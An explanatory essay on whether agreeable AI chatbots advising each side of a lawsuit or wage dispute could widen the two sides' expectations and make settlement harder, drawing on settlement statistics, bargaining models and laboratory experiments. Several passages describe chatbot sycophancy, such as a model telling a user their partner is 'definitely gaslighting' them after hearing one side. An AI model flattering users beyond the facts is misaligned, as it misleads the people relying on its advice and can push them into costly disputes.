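# Could agreeable AI advisers make lawsuits and negotiations harder to settle?

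## How disputes end, and what an agreeable AI adviser is

People in a dispute over money, work or property can now ask an AI chatbot whether they are in the right, what their claim is worth and whether to accept the other side's offer. Chatbots have some tendency to agree with the user. If both sides consult one, each may become more confident, which could make it harder for them to settle.

The worry builds on older research into bargaining. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed laboratory experiments and a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. It found a self-serving bias, a tendency to judge whatever favours oneself as fair or likely, and concluded that this bias is an important cause of failed negotiations and contributes to strikes. Those studies did not involve AI advice, which might strengthen the bias, leave it unchanged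 or correct it.

### From grievance to trial, or to a strike

A civil dispute starts with a grievance. For example, a tenant thinks the landlord had no right to keep the deposit, or a customer thinks the builder did only half the job. Many people let it drop. The rest usually make a demand, often in a letter or email that names a sum. The other side can pay, refuse or offer less, and many disputes end there without going to court.

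If that exchange does not resolve the dispute, the person with the grievance may file a lawsuit. The parties keep making offers while they exchange documents and argue over preliminary points, and a judge's ruling can change their positions. *Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) cites earlier research in which many cases settled shortly after a judge refused to dismiss them, which suggests that both sides learned something from the ruling about the strength of the claim.

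The case can then end in several ways. The parties may settle, agreeing to end the case, often in exchange for a payment. The plaintiff (the party who sued) may withdraw it. A judge may dismiss it for a legal defect, or decide it without a trial because no important fact is in dispute (summary judgment). A defendant who never responds can lose by default. The remaining cases go to trial.

In a wage dispute, a union and an employer exchange offers as a contract runs out. If they get stuck, they may bring in a mediator, who can suggest terms but cannot impose them. If mediation fails, the union may strike. Usually no judge will set the wage if the two sides can't agree. The pressure to agree comes from the pay workers lose and the output the employer loses during a strike, and talks normally continue while it is on.

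In either setting, an impasse is a negotiation that ends without agreement, so that a trial, a strike or a lost deal follows.

### Few trials, but fewer settlements than people think

Federal courts in the United States closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025. Only 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*, a table in U.S. Courts' annual statistics. The share was 4.3% in 1990 and 0.7% in 2023, when the courts closed 293,539 cases, according to the table's previous edition. Part of the fall since 2023 reflects a 39% rise in the number of cases closed, but the number of trials also dropped by a fifth. These figures exclude state courts, which would hear an ordinary deposit dispute.

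Not all of the other 99.6% settled. Alexander and colleagues trained a language model to classify the entries on court dockets, the courts' running logs of each case, and applied it to 346,916 federal civil cases filed in 2016 and 2017. In about 57% they found a sign that the parties had resolved at least part of the case themselves. When they counted only cases with an explicit sign of mutual agreement, the figure fell to 30%. Lawyers' websites often put the settlement rate at 95%, a number the researchers trace to studies that subtracted trials from filings and called the remainder "settlement".

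The gap between the two figures consists of cases that the plaintiff withdrew without further explanation. Some of those plaintiffs had struck a private deal and some had given up, and the docket seldom shows which. Alexander and colleagues lean towards the higher figure, since most earlier studies also put settlement above half. Their breakdown of the 292,911 cases with a single recorded ending looks like this:

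| How the case ended | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Settlement, with an explicit sign of agreement | 29.5% |
| Plaintiff withdrew, no sign of a deal on the docket | 25.9% |
| Other dismissal | 22.7% |
| Transfer to another court | 8.5% |
| Dismissal on an early motion by the defendant | 5.8% |
| Summary judgment | 4.1% |
| Default judgment | 2.6% |
| Administrative closing | 0.5% |
| Trial | 0.4% |

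Outcomes also vary widely by type of case. The parties themselves resolved between 75% and 80% of copyright and minimum-wage cases in this group, but roughly 15% or fewer of prisoners' suits over their living conditions. Outcomes vary in state courts too. Barkai and Kent, in *Let's Stop Spreading Rumors About Settlement and Litigation*, compared Hawaii court records from 1996 and 2007 and found that 88% of tort cases (claims over injuries and similar wrongs) settled, but only around half of most other types did.

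The right definition of settlement depends on what one wants to know. Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, got different rates from the same 3,300 or so federal cases depending on whether they treated settlement as a sign that the plaintiff had won something or as the absence of a court decision. The trial rate is a particularly poor measure of impasse, because a judge may grant summary judgment after months of failed talks, ending the case without a trial.

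### What an impasse costs

Suppose a tenant moves out and the landlord keeps the whole $1,500 deposit, citing a stained carpet and the cost of repainting. A hearing would cost the tenant $200 in fees and unpaid time off and the landlord $300, and the judge would order the landlord to return $900. If they agree on $900 beforehand, the tenant gets the same amount back and they save $500 between them. Many other settlements would split that saving differently and still leave both better off than a hearing. If they can't agree, they lose the $500. A strike causes the same kind of loss on a larger scale, since nobody gets back the wages and output lost while it lasts.

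Settlement also spares both sides the risk of a bad result at trial. Alexander and colleagues note that members of the public have told researchers they prefer settlement to trial because it is "cheaper and quicker".

Trials do have value, though, because court decisions show everyone else what the law requires. If every case settled, later litigants would have little to go on in judging their own chances. A settlement can also be a bad bargain. If a tenant is about to accept $300 because she doesn't know her claim is worth $900, an adviser who talked her out of it would help her, even at the risk of an impasse. Impasses are hardest to defend when they arise because each side overestimates the strength of its own case.

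### One deposit, two strong cases

Suppose both parties now consult the same chatbot, and neither lies to it. The tenant writes that she lived in the flat for four years, that the carpet was old when she arrived and that the landlord never made an inventory. The chatbot replies that her claim is strong and that she should hold out for the full $1,500. The landlord tells it about a large wine stain, his photographs of it and the invoice from the decorator. It replies that his deductions look well founded and that he, too, has a strong case.

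Side-affirming advice supports whichever party asked for it, so two opponents can each hear that they are right. One of them may well be right, but they cannot both have the better claim to the same money.

An obvious cause is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the facts support. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) attributes it partly to training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement over accuracy. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gives a typical example. A user describes a quarrel with a partner, and the model, having heard only the user's side, agrees that the partner is "definitely gaslighting" them.

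But a chatbot can give side-affirming advice without being sycophantic. It could give the landlord and the tenant opposite answers because each supplied different facts, which taken alone support the person who supplied them. Training a model to be more candid will not tell it about the wine stain, but the model might find out by asking the tenant what the landlord would say. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) quotes Max Beckett of the British price-comparison website Uswitch, who points out that a chatbot has only the information its user provides, whereas a solicitor is trained to ask for details that could change the position.

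### How many people ask

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). How many of them ask legal questions is less clear. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults in late May 2026, and 21% said they had used a chatbot for a legal question in the past seven days, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). But the *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) from Clio, which sells software to law firms, found that only 24% of adults had ever done so. These figures are hard to reconcile, because together they would mean that nearly everyone who had ever asked a chatbot about the law had done so within a single week. The weekly figure is probably too high, because Morning Consult polled online, where heavy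 AI users are easier to reach, and because people are often unsure whether something happened last week or last month.

JUSTICE, a British law-reform charity, and university researchers surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026 for *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the figure was 26%. Seventy-seven users shared their conversations, which covered problems such as faulty goods, tenancy deposits, dismissals and debts. Many wanted a letter drafted or legal language explained. Some wanted reassurance, and one, with a possible medical negligence claim, asked whether the chatbot agreed with their assessment.

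Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on AI alone. On average they drew on 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for everyone else, which should reduce the chatbot's influence. But a smaller share of them had seen a solicitor (33.9%, against 44.6% of the others), and a solicitor is the adviser best placed to say that a claim is weak.

Other surveys are less exact but also suggest that the habit has spread beyond a fringe. The Uswitch survey of 2,000 people that Rose reports found that 39% would consider asking AI instead of a solicitor, and 18% had made a personal decision on a chatbot's advice alone. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed people who use AI for company or emotional support, and 30% had used it to think through legal matters. Anthropic sampled Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance.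 Of those requests, 12% were about relationships, where many quarrels never reach court.

### From advice to impasse, and why filings are a different matter

For the chatbot to cause an impasse over the deposit, its advice must first change what somebody believes. Say the tenant expected to get $900 back and now expects $1,400. The new belief must then change what she demands, and it may not, because she might be sure she would win $1,400 and still take $900 to end the dispute. Finally, the two sides' demands must move so far apart that no sum suits both better than continuing the dispute. The chatbot can also make a deal easier, by telling the tenant that her claim is weaker than she thought.

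Lawyers have begun to describe something like the first two steps. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, reports that some clients of a law firm in Columbus, Ohio, tell their lawyers what outcome to expect based on AI advice, even when it contradicts the lawyers' own advice. An employment lawyer in Ontario has had frank conversations with clients who want to bring legally invalid claims after consulting AI. This evidence is thin because it comes from two firms, clients had inflated hopes long before chatbots, and lawyers would have little reason to mention clients whose hopes AI had lowered. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

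AI could also increase the number of lawsuits without making any of them harder to settle, and the two effects are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical town, 100 deposit disputes a year reach court and 60 of them settle. Chatbots then make claims easier to write, so 200 reach court and 120 settle. The court is twice as busy, but the share that settles is still 60%. In a second town that started with the same figures, the court still receives 100 cases, but only 40 now settle. The impasse rate, the share of negotiations that end without agreement, has risen by half there, from 40% to 60%.

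Real court records will be harder to interpret than those of either town. If most of the additional claims are weak and judges dismiss them within weeks, the share of cases that settle will fall even though nobody has bargained differently. The additional plaintiffs might be people who would once have dropped a good claim, and many would count it as a gain that they now sue. Or they might be people who would once have settled after a letter or two, in which case the negotiation failed before the court had any record of it. A count of filings cannot separate these groups. Researchers would have to follow similar disputes from the first demand, some with AI advice and some without, and see how many end in a deal.

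## When two sides can settle, and how advice changes it

A trial costs both sides money, so two parties who agree about how it would end should be able to settle. They have a reason to go to trial only if they disagree by enough to outweigh the costs. William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner built a model on this idea in the early 1970s, according to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee). *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) used the model to compare rules on who pays the legal costs. In the model, settlement depends on what each party believes a trial would bring, so an adviser can affect it by changing those beliefs.

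### The settlement range

Suppose a claimant would receive W if she won her lawsuit and nothing if she lost. She estimates her chance of winning at p, and the defendant estimates it at d. Each side would pay its own trial costs, which together come to C.

On average, the claimant expects a trial to bring her pW minus her costs. She would rather have any larger sum now, so this is her minimum. The defendant expects a trial to cost him dW plus his own costs, and that is his maximum. The settlement range lies between these two amounts. It exists when:

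pW − claimant's costs ≤ dW + defendant's costs

Moving the costs to one side gives:

(p − d)W ≤ C

The expectation gap, p − d, is the claimant's estimate of her chance of winning minus the defendant's estimate of it. The parties can settle if their disagreement in dollars, (p − d)W, is no more than C, the cost of the trial they would avoid. The gap can therefore be at most C/W.

Suppose the award is $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The claimant puts her chance of winning at 60%, and the defendant puts it at 45%. She will take anything above $45,000 and he will pay anything up to $60,000, so they have $15,000 of room. If she instead puts her chance at 70% and he puts it at 35%, her minimum is $55,000 and his maximum is $50,000, so no settlement is acceptable to both. The gap between their estimates is now 0.35, which exceeds the limit of 0.30.

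Optimism makes settlement harder only if it widens the gap between the two sides' estimates. If the claimant's estimate were 90% and the defendant's 75%, the settlement range would run from $75,000 to $90,000, as wide as before. An adviser that gave both sides the same wrong answer would lead them to settle for the wrong amount but would not cause an impasse.

The parties can also disagree about the size of the award. Gallice (2011), in *Self-serving biased reference points*, places the self-serving bias in what people think they deserve. Suppose both sides think the claimant has an even chance of winning, but she expects a win to bring $140,000 and the defendant expects $70,000. The least she will accept is again $55,000 and the most he will pay is $50,000, so they cannot settle. In the deposit dispute, where a hearing would cost the tenant $200 and the landlord $300, the two can settle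 for anything from $700 to $1,200 if both expect the judge to award $900. If a chatbot persuades the tenant to expect $1,400, she will take no less than $1,200, the most the landlord will pay. If either side then becomes any more optimistic, no settlement will satisfy both.

People who dislike risk settle more readily than these sums suggest. In Shavell's example, a plaintiff who has $5,000 is suing for $10,000. If she cared only about the average outcome, she would go to trial once she put her chance of winning at 75%. Because she fears losing, she would still accept a $6,400 settlement at 76%, although a trial is worth $6,600 to her on average. Advice that makes her feel sure of winning raises her estimate of her chances and removes much of that fear.

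Parties without a settlement range cannot settle, but the model also assumes that parties with one will. Klerman and Lee call this second assumption "much less obvious". Some parties with a range may fail to agree, so any impasse rate the model produces is a minimum.

### Three ways an AI adviser could move the impasse rate

Suppose many lawsuits have the same award and costs, but the expectation gap varies from case to case. The gaps follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.15. On average, the claimant rates her chance of winning ten percentage points higher than her opponent does, though in about a quarter of cases she rates it lower. In about 9% of cases, the gap exceeds the limit of 0.30 and the two sides cannot settle.

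An AI adviser could change that figure by flattering each side, giving both sides the same information, or making trials cheaper. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| What changes | Mean gap | Spread | Limit | Cases that cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Side-affirming advice widens the average gap | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 16% |
| The average gap widens, but shared information cuts the spread | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 7% |
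| Litigation gets cheaper, with the original gaps | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 25% |

A five-point increase in the average gap would be hard to notice in any one person, since it could come from claimants and defendants each feeling 2.5 points more confident. Yet it raises the impasse rate by about three quarters, because many cases that were just inside the limit move past it.

Shared information can make settlement easier. Much of the spread presumably arises because one party has misread the law or doesn't know what such claims usually fetch. If both parties consult a chatbot that gives accurate information on these points, their estimates could move closer together even if it also flatters each of them a little. Cutting the spread by a quarter, to 0.1125, would exactly cancel the five-point shift. A smaller spread helps only while the average gap is below the limit. If the average were above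 the limit, making the cases more alike would leave more of them unable to settle.

*Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) models an extreme case in which an AI predicts the verdict perfectly and a party can prove to the other what it predicted. A party with a favourable forecast reveals it. If a party stays silent and the other side knows it bought a forecast, the other side can infer that the forecast was unfavourable. Both sides then expect the same verdict, so they settle or the claimant gives up. Real chatbot answers should persuade an opponent less, because the opponent cannot tell how the user phrased the question or how many times they asked it.

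Cheaper litigation can prevent settlements even if nobody's beliefs change. The parties save less by settling, so a smaller disagreement is enough to block a deal. With a $100,000 award, cutting the total cost of a trial by $1,000 has the same effect as adding one percentage point to the average gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances. An entirely honest AI could therefore cause more impasses than a flattering one, if it made trials cheap enough. Each impasse would cost less, but in this example total trial costs would still rise from about $270,000 to about $500,000 per 100 disputes.

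AI may or may not make trials cheaper. Financier Worldwide's *Discovery disrupted* (2026) notes that people often blame the scarcity of civil trials on the cost of discovery, when the parties exchange documents. AI could do much of the work of reading those documents. But the essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that when both sides become more productive, each has to do more and better legal work to get the same result, so total costs may not fall.

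AI more obviously lowers the cost of starting a case. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models a person who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Going alone beats dropping it if the claim's value times the chance of winning exceeds the cost of drafting the papers. If drafting takes $1,000 worth of effort and she would win a quarter of the time, the claim must be worth more than $4,000. If AI halves the effort, that threshold falls to $2,000. This saving does not shrink the settlement range in a filed case, because the claimant has already drafted the complaint and only future costs affect that range.

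The three effects also interact. If side-affirming advice raises the average gap to 0.15 and trials cost $20,000 in total, 37% of cases cannot settle. Cutting the spread to 0.10 lowers that share only to 31%, a much smaller relative reduction than when trials cost $30,000.

### Advice to one side, and advice to both

In the earlier example, the claimant puts her chance of winning at 60% and the defendant puts it at 45%. If only she consults a chatbot and raises her estimate to 70%, the settlement range shrinks to between $55,000 and $60,000, but they can still settle. If he also consults one and lowers his estimate of her chance to 35%, the range disappears. Across the many cases, advice that moves a party's estimate by five points in its own favour raises the impasse rate from 9% to 16% if only claimants receive it, and to 25% if both sides do.

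Such advice can benefit the party who receives it. Suppose the claimant is timid at first and puts her chance of winning at 40%. The two sides can then settle anywhere from $25,000 to $60,000, and if they split the difference she gets $42,500. If a chatbot persuades her that her chance is 50%, her minimum rises to $35,000 and the midpoint to $47,500. She gains $5,000, and the two sides can still settle anywhere from $35,000 to $60,000. Gallice cites work by Bar-Gill, who found that optimism can persist in a population because optimists extract better settlements. Either party may therefore benefit from a flattering adviser as long as the other doesn't have one.

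Candid advice to one side can be enough to make a settlement possible. When the claimant put her chance of winning at 70% and the defendant put it at 35%, no amount was acceptable to both. If an adviser brings her estimate down to 55% and his stays the same, her minimum falls to $40,000, which is $10,000 less than the most he would pay. This works even if the adviser is wrong about the case, as long as her estimate moves close enough to his. If he is the one who is wrong, she avoids a trial but accepts a lower settlement.

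### When the loser pays both sides' costs

American litigants usually pay their own costs whatever the result, while in most of England and Canada the loser pays both sides' costs (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018, *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*). In the basic model, the loser-pays rule discourages settlement because each optimist expects the other side to pay.

Under this rule, the claimant expects to receive pW from a trial and to pay the whole of C if she loses, so her minimum is pW − (1 − p)C. The defendant expects to pay both the award and all the costs if she wins, so his maximum is d(W + C). A settlement range exists when:

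(p − d)(W + C) ≤ C

If the loser pays both sides' costs, the limit on the gap becomes C/(W + C). With the same $100,000 award and $30,000 in total costs, the limit falls from 0.30 to about 0.23. Suppose the claimant puts her chance of winning at 65% and the defendant puts it at 40%. If each side pays its own costs, they can settle for between $50,000 and $55,000. If the loser pays, the claimant's minimum is $54,500 and the defendant's maximum is $52,000, so they cannot settle. Among the many cases, the loser-pays rule raises the share that cannot settle from 9% to 19%, and a five-point side-affirming shift raises it further to about 30%.

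Loser-pays rules also affect who sues. When both sides' costs are equal, Shavell's model implies that the rule makes suing less attractive to people who put their chance of winning below one half and more attractive to people who put it above. Suppose each side's costs are $15,000. A claimant who puts her chance at 45% expects to pay $16,500 under loser-pays, which is more than if she paid only her own costs. If a chatbot raises her estimate to 55%, she expects to pay $13,500, which is less.

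Fear of risk can offset some of this, since losing at trial costs more under loser-pays. Shavell also argues that where most claims have a low chance of success, loser-pays could reduce the total number of trials, because the drop in suits would outweigh the fall in the share that settles. The evidence is mixed. Vasserman and Yildiz cite research on Florida, where medical malpractice suits that plaintiffs did not drop were more likely to reach trial under loser-pays. A comparison of district courts with and without the rule found no significant difference in the lawsuits that people pursued.

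### Offers that pay but seem unfair

So far we have assumed that the parties care only about money. But people also turn down offers that would leave them better off financially, because accepting would feel like letting the other side get away with something. Some want their case heard in court.

To add this to the model, suppose the claimant at 60% would need $8,000 more than her $45,000 minimum to accept an offer without feeling cheated. The defendant feels the same way about paying, and will settle only for at least $8,000 less than his $60,000 maximum. She now wants at least $53,000, and he will pay at most $52,000. Their forecasts haven't changed, and a trial would still cost them $30,000 in total, but each prefers it to any deal the other would accept.

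An adviser could therefore cause an impasse without discussing the odds of winning. Telling a claimant "You have every right to be angry" may raise the lowest offer she will accept, even if she knows exactly how a judge would rule. A chatbot that forecasts accurately but sympathises too freely would pass a test of its legal predictions and still make disputes harder to settle.

People may also disagree about what is fair. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree, but otherwise one gets $40 and the other gets $10. The person with the $40 fallback may think each should receive their fallback plus half of the remaining $50, which gives her $65. The other may think $50 each is fair. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* (Kohnz, 2006) models such disagreements in a game where one person makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. The two can still reach a deal if the person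 making the offer understands the other's view, because she will offer just enough for the other to accept. Talks can break down when she is naive, meaning that she assumes the other shares her idea of fairness, and so offers too little.

On this account, a chatbot could prevent some impasses without changing anyone's mind about what is fair, simply by explaining to the landlord how the tenant sees the matter so that he makes an offer she can accept. Side-affirming advice makes such an offer less likely if it presents his view as the one any reasonable person would hold. However, Kohnz's model covers only one-shot offers, and in a longer negotiation the landlord could learn from a refusal.

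Gallice asked whether disappointment makes settling even harder. In his model, people feel a settlement as a loss if it falls short of what they expected from a trial. To his surprise, he found that this causes no additional trials. If a settlement range exists, a deal in the middle of it leaves both sides better off than they expected to be after a trial, so neither is disappointed.

### Impasses that better forecasts would not prevent

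Economists have other explanations for failed talks, and in some of them an adviser matters much less. The most influential is private information. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) models a defendant who knows how likely he is to lose and a claimant who does not.

Suppose half of all defendants would lose 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, with the same award and costs as before. The claimant cannot tell which kind she faces. If she demands $45,000, both kinds will pay. If she demands $85,000, only a defendant with a weak case will pay, and the others will go to trial, where she can expect $15,000 after costs. The higher demand brings her $50,000 on average, so she makes it, and half the cases go to trial even though she correctly estimated her average chance of winning at 50%.

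A chatbot given only her side can't tell her what the defendant knows, but it can change, for better or worse, her estimate of how likely he is to have a weak case. The high demand is better for her as long as she thinks more than about 43% of defendants have weak cases. If the chatbot persuaded her that the figure was 40%, she would ask for $45,000 and every case would settle. Raising her estimate from 50% to 60% would make no difference, because she would make the high demand either way.

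Disclosing the facts is a more reliable remedy. Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Settlement and Trial*, describe a model by Sobel in which the defendant must reveal what he knows if the claimant rejects his first offer. This requirement always reduces the chance of a trial, and it leaves the claimant better off and the defendant worse off. An AI adviser that told a claimant which documents to request might therefore do more to help the parties settle than one that estimated her odds of winning.

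Bluffing can also prevent a settlement. Daughety and Reinganum explain a model by Reinganum and Wilde in which only the claimant knows how large her losses are. If defendants paid every demand, claimants with small losses would demand as much as those with large ones. Defendants therefore have to reject high demands more often than low ones, so some claimants who told the truth end up at trial. A chatbot can help anyone write a demand that looks well founded. If a careful letter used to signal a serious claim, defendants may now trust such letters less.

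A reputation for toughness can be useful too. Kohnz cites a model by Heifetz and Segev in which toughness makes a deal less likely but improves its terms. A negotiator who wants to seem immovable might show the other side a chatbot's inflated valuation without believing it. Correcting the valuation would not make that negotiator more willing to settle, because they already know it is too high.

Finally, the person who negotiates may not be the one who bears the costs. Suppose the claimant's lawyer takes a third of what she receives and pays the $15,000 for a trial himself. As Klerman and Lee point out, such a client pays the same percentage whether the case settles or not, so she saves nothing by settling. With a 60% chance of winning, she would lose money on average by accepting less than $60,000. Her lawyer would make an average of $5,000 from a trial after costs, so he would earn more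 from any settlement above $15,000. A chatbot that tells her to resist his pressure to settle might save her from a poor deal at $30,000. At $59,000 the same advice would probably be a mistake, since the defendant will pay only $1,000 more and she would have to endure a trial.

### Optimism does not always delay a deal

Two sides may agree at once even when both are too optimistic. In *Bargaining with Optimism*, Yildiz (2010) considers the simple model appropriate for lawsuits where the parties disagree about what a judge will decide. He warns that it can mislead when the parties are instead optimistic about their own bargaining power, as a union and an employer may be in wage talks.

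Suppose two people are dividing a dollar. In each round, chance decides which of them makes an offer, and every round of delay destroys a tenth of the dollar's value. Each believes he has a 75% chance of making the next offer, which cannot be true of both. Yildiz proved in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that they still agree immediately if they will stay optimistic enough for long enough.

This is because making the offer is worth little. Whoever makes it must give the other person enough that he won't wait, and an optimist expects a lot from waiting. With these numbers, the amounts the two expect from the next round add up to about $1.03. That is worth only $0.93 today, so they can divide the dollar now and both be satisfied.

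A deadline changes this. In the last round, the person making the offer can take the whole dollar, because the other gets nothing by refusing. Each expects $0.75 from that round, so together they expect $1.50, which is worth $1.35 one round earlier. No split of the dollar can satisfy both, so they wait.

Optimistic parties also wait when they expect new evidence to prove them right and persuade their opponents. Vasserman and Yildiz apply this to lawsuits, where a decisive document or witness might turn up before the trial. Parties who are only slightly optimistic settle at once or well before the trial date. More optimistic parties wait for the evidence and settle at the last moment if it doesn't appear, and those who are more optimistic still go to trial. Side-affirming advice might therefore delay settlements before it leads to more trials, especially if it assures each party that the documents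 will support its case.

### Which disputes reach trial

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that close cases are the most likely to go to trial. Klerman and Lee illustrate why. Suppose a claimant thinks the facts put her exactly on the line between winning and losing, so she gives herself a 50% chance. A defendant who reads the same facts as slightly worse for her (by one standard deviation of the usual error) puts her chance at 16%. That 34-point gap is enough to prevent a settlement in the $100,000 case. If her claim is instead so weak that she gives herself about a 2% chance, a defendant who reads the facts as worse for her by the same amount puts her chance at 0.1%. They differ by about two points and can easily settle.

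A mildly flattering chatbot should therefore do most of its damage in close cases, where a small change in how someone reads the facts changes their forecast a lot. In a hopeless case, the chatbot would have to be badly wrong to have much effect on the forecast.

Priest and Klein also predicted that claimants would win about half of all trials if both sides had the same amount at stake and forecast accurately. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all the studies that checked found some other rate, although those studies could seldom establish that the conditions held. Private information instead leads the better-informed side to win more often. In the example with two kinds of defendant, the claimant would win half of all cases if every case went to trial. But the defendants with weak cases settle, so she wins only 30% of trials.

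Medical malpractice claims show something similar. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which Studdert and Mello had experts review the files of settled and tried claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. If claimants who had consulted a chatbot began to lose more of their trials, the reason could be that AI had encouraged weak claims or that defendants were settling more of the strong ones.

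## Laboratory bargaining: fairness judgments and failed settlements

Laboratory experiments suggest that people's errors lean in their own favour, whereas George Priest and Benjamin Klein assumed that each side in a lawsuit is as likely to overestimate its value as to underestimate it. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, describe an early questionnaire by Messick and Sentis about fair pay. When people imagined that they had worked ten hours and someone else had earned $25 for seven, they thought they deserved $35.24 on average, but they thought $30.29 was fair when the other person had worked the ten hours.

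### A simulated strike

Thompson and Loewenstein tested whether this bias makes it harder to reach a deal. In their first experiment, 42 business students formed 21 pairs, with one student representing the union at a small steel company and the other representing management. Both read the same five-page description of the dispute and privately wrote down the wage they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. They then exchanged written offers without speaking. Each exchange counted as a day. If two days passed without a deal, a strike began, and its daily cost to both sides rose the longer it lasted. The students' course grades depended on how well they did compared with others in the same role.

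On average, the union side thought a wage of $10.61 was fair and the management side thought $10.46. Strikes lasted an average of 7.4 days, and under the rules of the exercise, a strike that long cost the two sides about $2.2 million combined. The 15-cent gap between the two wages was worth only $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to the company.

Pairs who disagreed more about the fair wage tended to have longer strikes, by about 1.4 days for each additional ten cents of disagreement. But the same equation predicts a strike of 5.4 days for a pair who agreed completely, so the average disagreement accounts for only about two of the average strike's 7.4 days. Bluffing and the difficulty of reaching a deal by exchanging only numbers may explain some of the rest.

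In the second experiment, 180 participants bargained in pairs over a teacher's salary between $24,000 and $26,000. Each side knew exactly what every salary and every day of strike was worth to the other, yet only four of the 90 pairs avoided a strike. Half the pairs stated a fair salary before they bargained and half afterwards. The teachers' figure exceeded the school board's by an average of $355 in the pairs asked before and $170 in those asked afterwards. The gap's correlation with the length of the strike was 0.50 when measured before bargaining and 0.07 when measured afterwards. If long strikes had made the two sides disagree more about fairness, the gap measured afterwards should have had the stronger correlation.

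Some pairs also received a page of background about the previous year. It mentioned larger classes, for example, but also the board's offer to reimburse tuition. A separate group of readers had judged the page neutral. Even so, teachers who read it thought a higher salary was fair than teachers who did not ($25,273 against $25,122). Only 22% of these pairs settled on the obvious even split of $25,000, compared with 43% of the others. Thompson and Loewenstein warn that giving negotiators more information can "throw fuel on the fires of dispute". Their results only partly support this, because the background did not significantly change the board's idea of a fair salary and had no direct effect on the length of strikes.

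### The Texas motorcycle case

In a lawsuit, the two sides can disagree about what a judge will do as well as about what is fair. For *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas accident case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. A judge had read the same material and set the award at $30,560, but the students did not know the figure. Each student privately predicted the award and wrote down what settlement would be fair. Each pair then had half an hour to settle. The defendant started with $10 and had to give the claimant $1 for every $10,000 of the settlement or, if they did not settle, of the judge's award.

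Both students in each pair knew they had read identical material. In a review of economic experiments on legal questions, McAdams (1998) reports that claimants still predicted an award $14,527 higher on average than defendants did, and considered a settlement $17,709 higher to be fair. Pairs who disagreed more were less likely to settle. Disagreement about fairness predicted impasse slightly better than disagreement about what the judge would award, which suggests that some students rejected offers because they seemed unfair, regardless of what they expected from a trial.

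The researchers also varied the legal costs a pair would pay if they failed to settle, but this did not significantly change how often they settled. Stanley and Coursey had found the same in a simpler experiment in 1990. Both results are evidence against the idea that cheaper trials would lead to more impasses. One explanation, reported by McAdams, is that people judged fairness on the merits of the case and ignored the costs. If litigants behave the same way, an AI that halved the cost of a trial would prevent fewer settlements than the basic model implies. But these students were playing for a few dollars, and people facing legal bills of thousands may give costs more weight.

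Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with 49 pairs of business students. About half of the students first listed the weaknesses in their own case. In the 39 pairs that settled, the claimant's prediction of the award exceeded the defendant's by $6,562 on average. In the ten that did not settle, the difference was $41,800.

Even a difference of $41,800 should have left room for a deal at the start. The students submitted sealed bids every five minutes, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for each of the first five rounds that ended without a settlement. A pair that settled in the first round therefore saved $50,000 in total, more than the difference between them. After one failed round, only $40,000 was left to save, and no settlement would have suited both sides. By the sixth and last round, they had already run up all the fees, so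 leaving the decision to the judge cost nothing extra. Real litigants still have to pay for the trial, so they have more reason to settle at the last minute than these students did.

### Learning one's side before or after reading the file

These results don't prove that biased forecasts cause impasses. A combative claimant might predict a large award and also refuse reasonable offers, in which case her combativeness would explain both.

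*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, dealt with this problem by varying when people learned which side they were on. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), give the order of events. Students in the first group learned their role, read the Texas file, predicted the award, stated a fair settlement and then bargained. The second group read the file and wrote down both figures before learning their role, just before bargaining.

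By the time they negotiated, students in both groups knew their side, had read the same file and had the same money at stake. The researchers had assigned the students to the groups, so combative people should have been about equally common in both. The important difference was whether the students had known their side while they read the file and made their forecasts.

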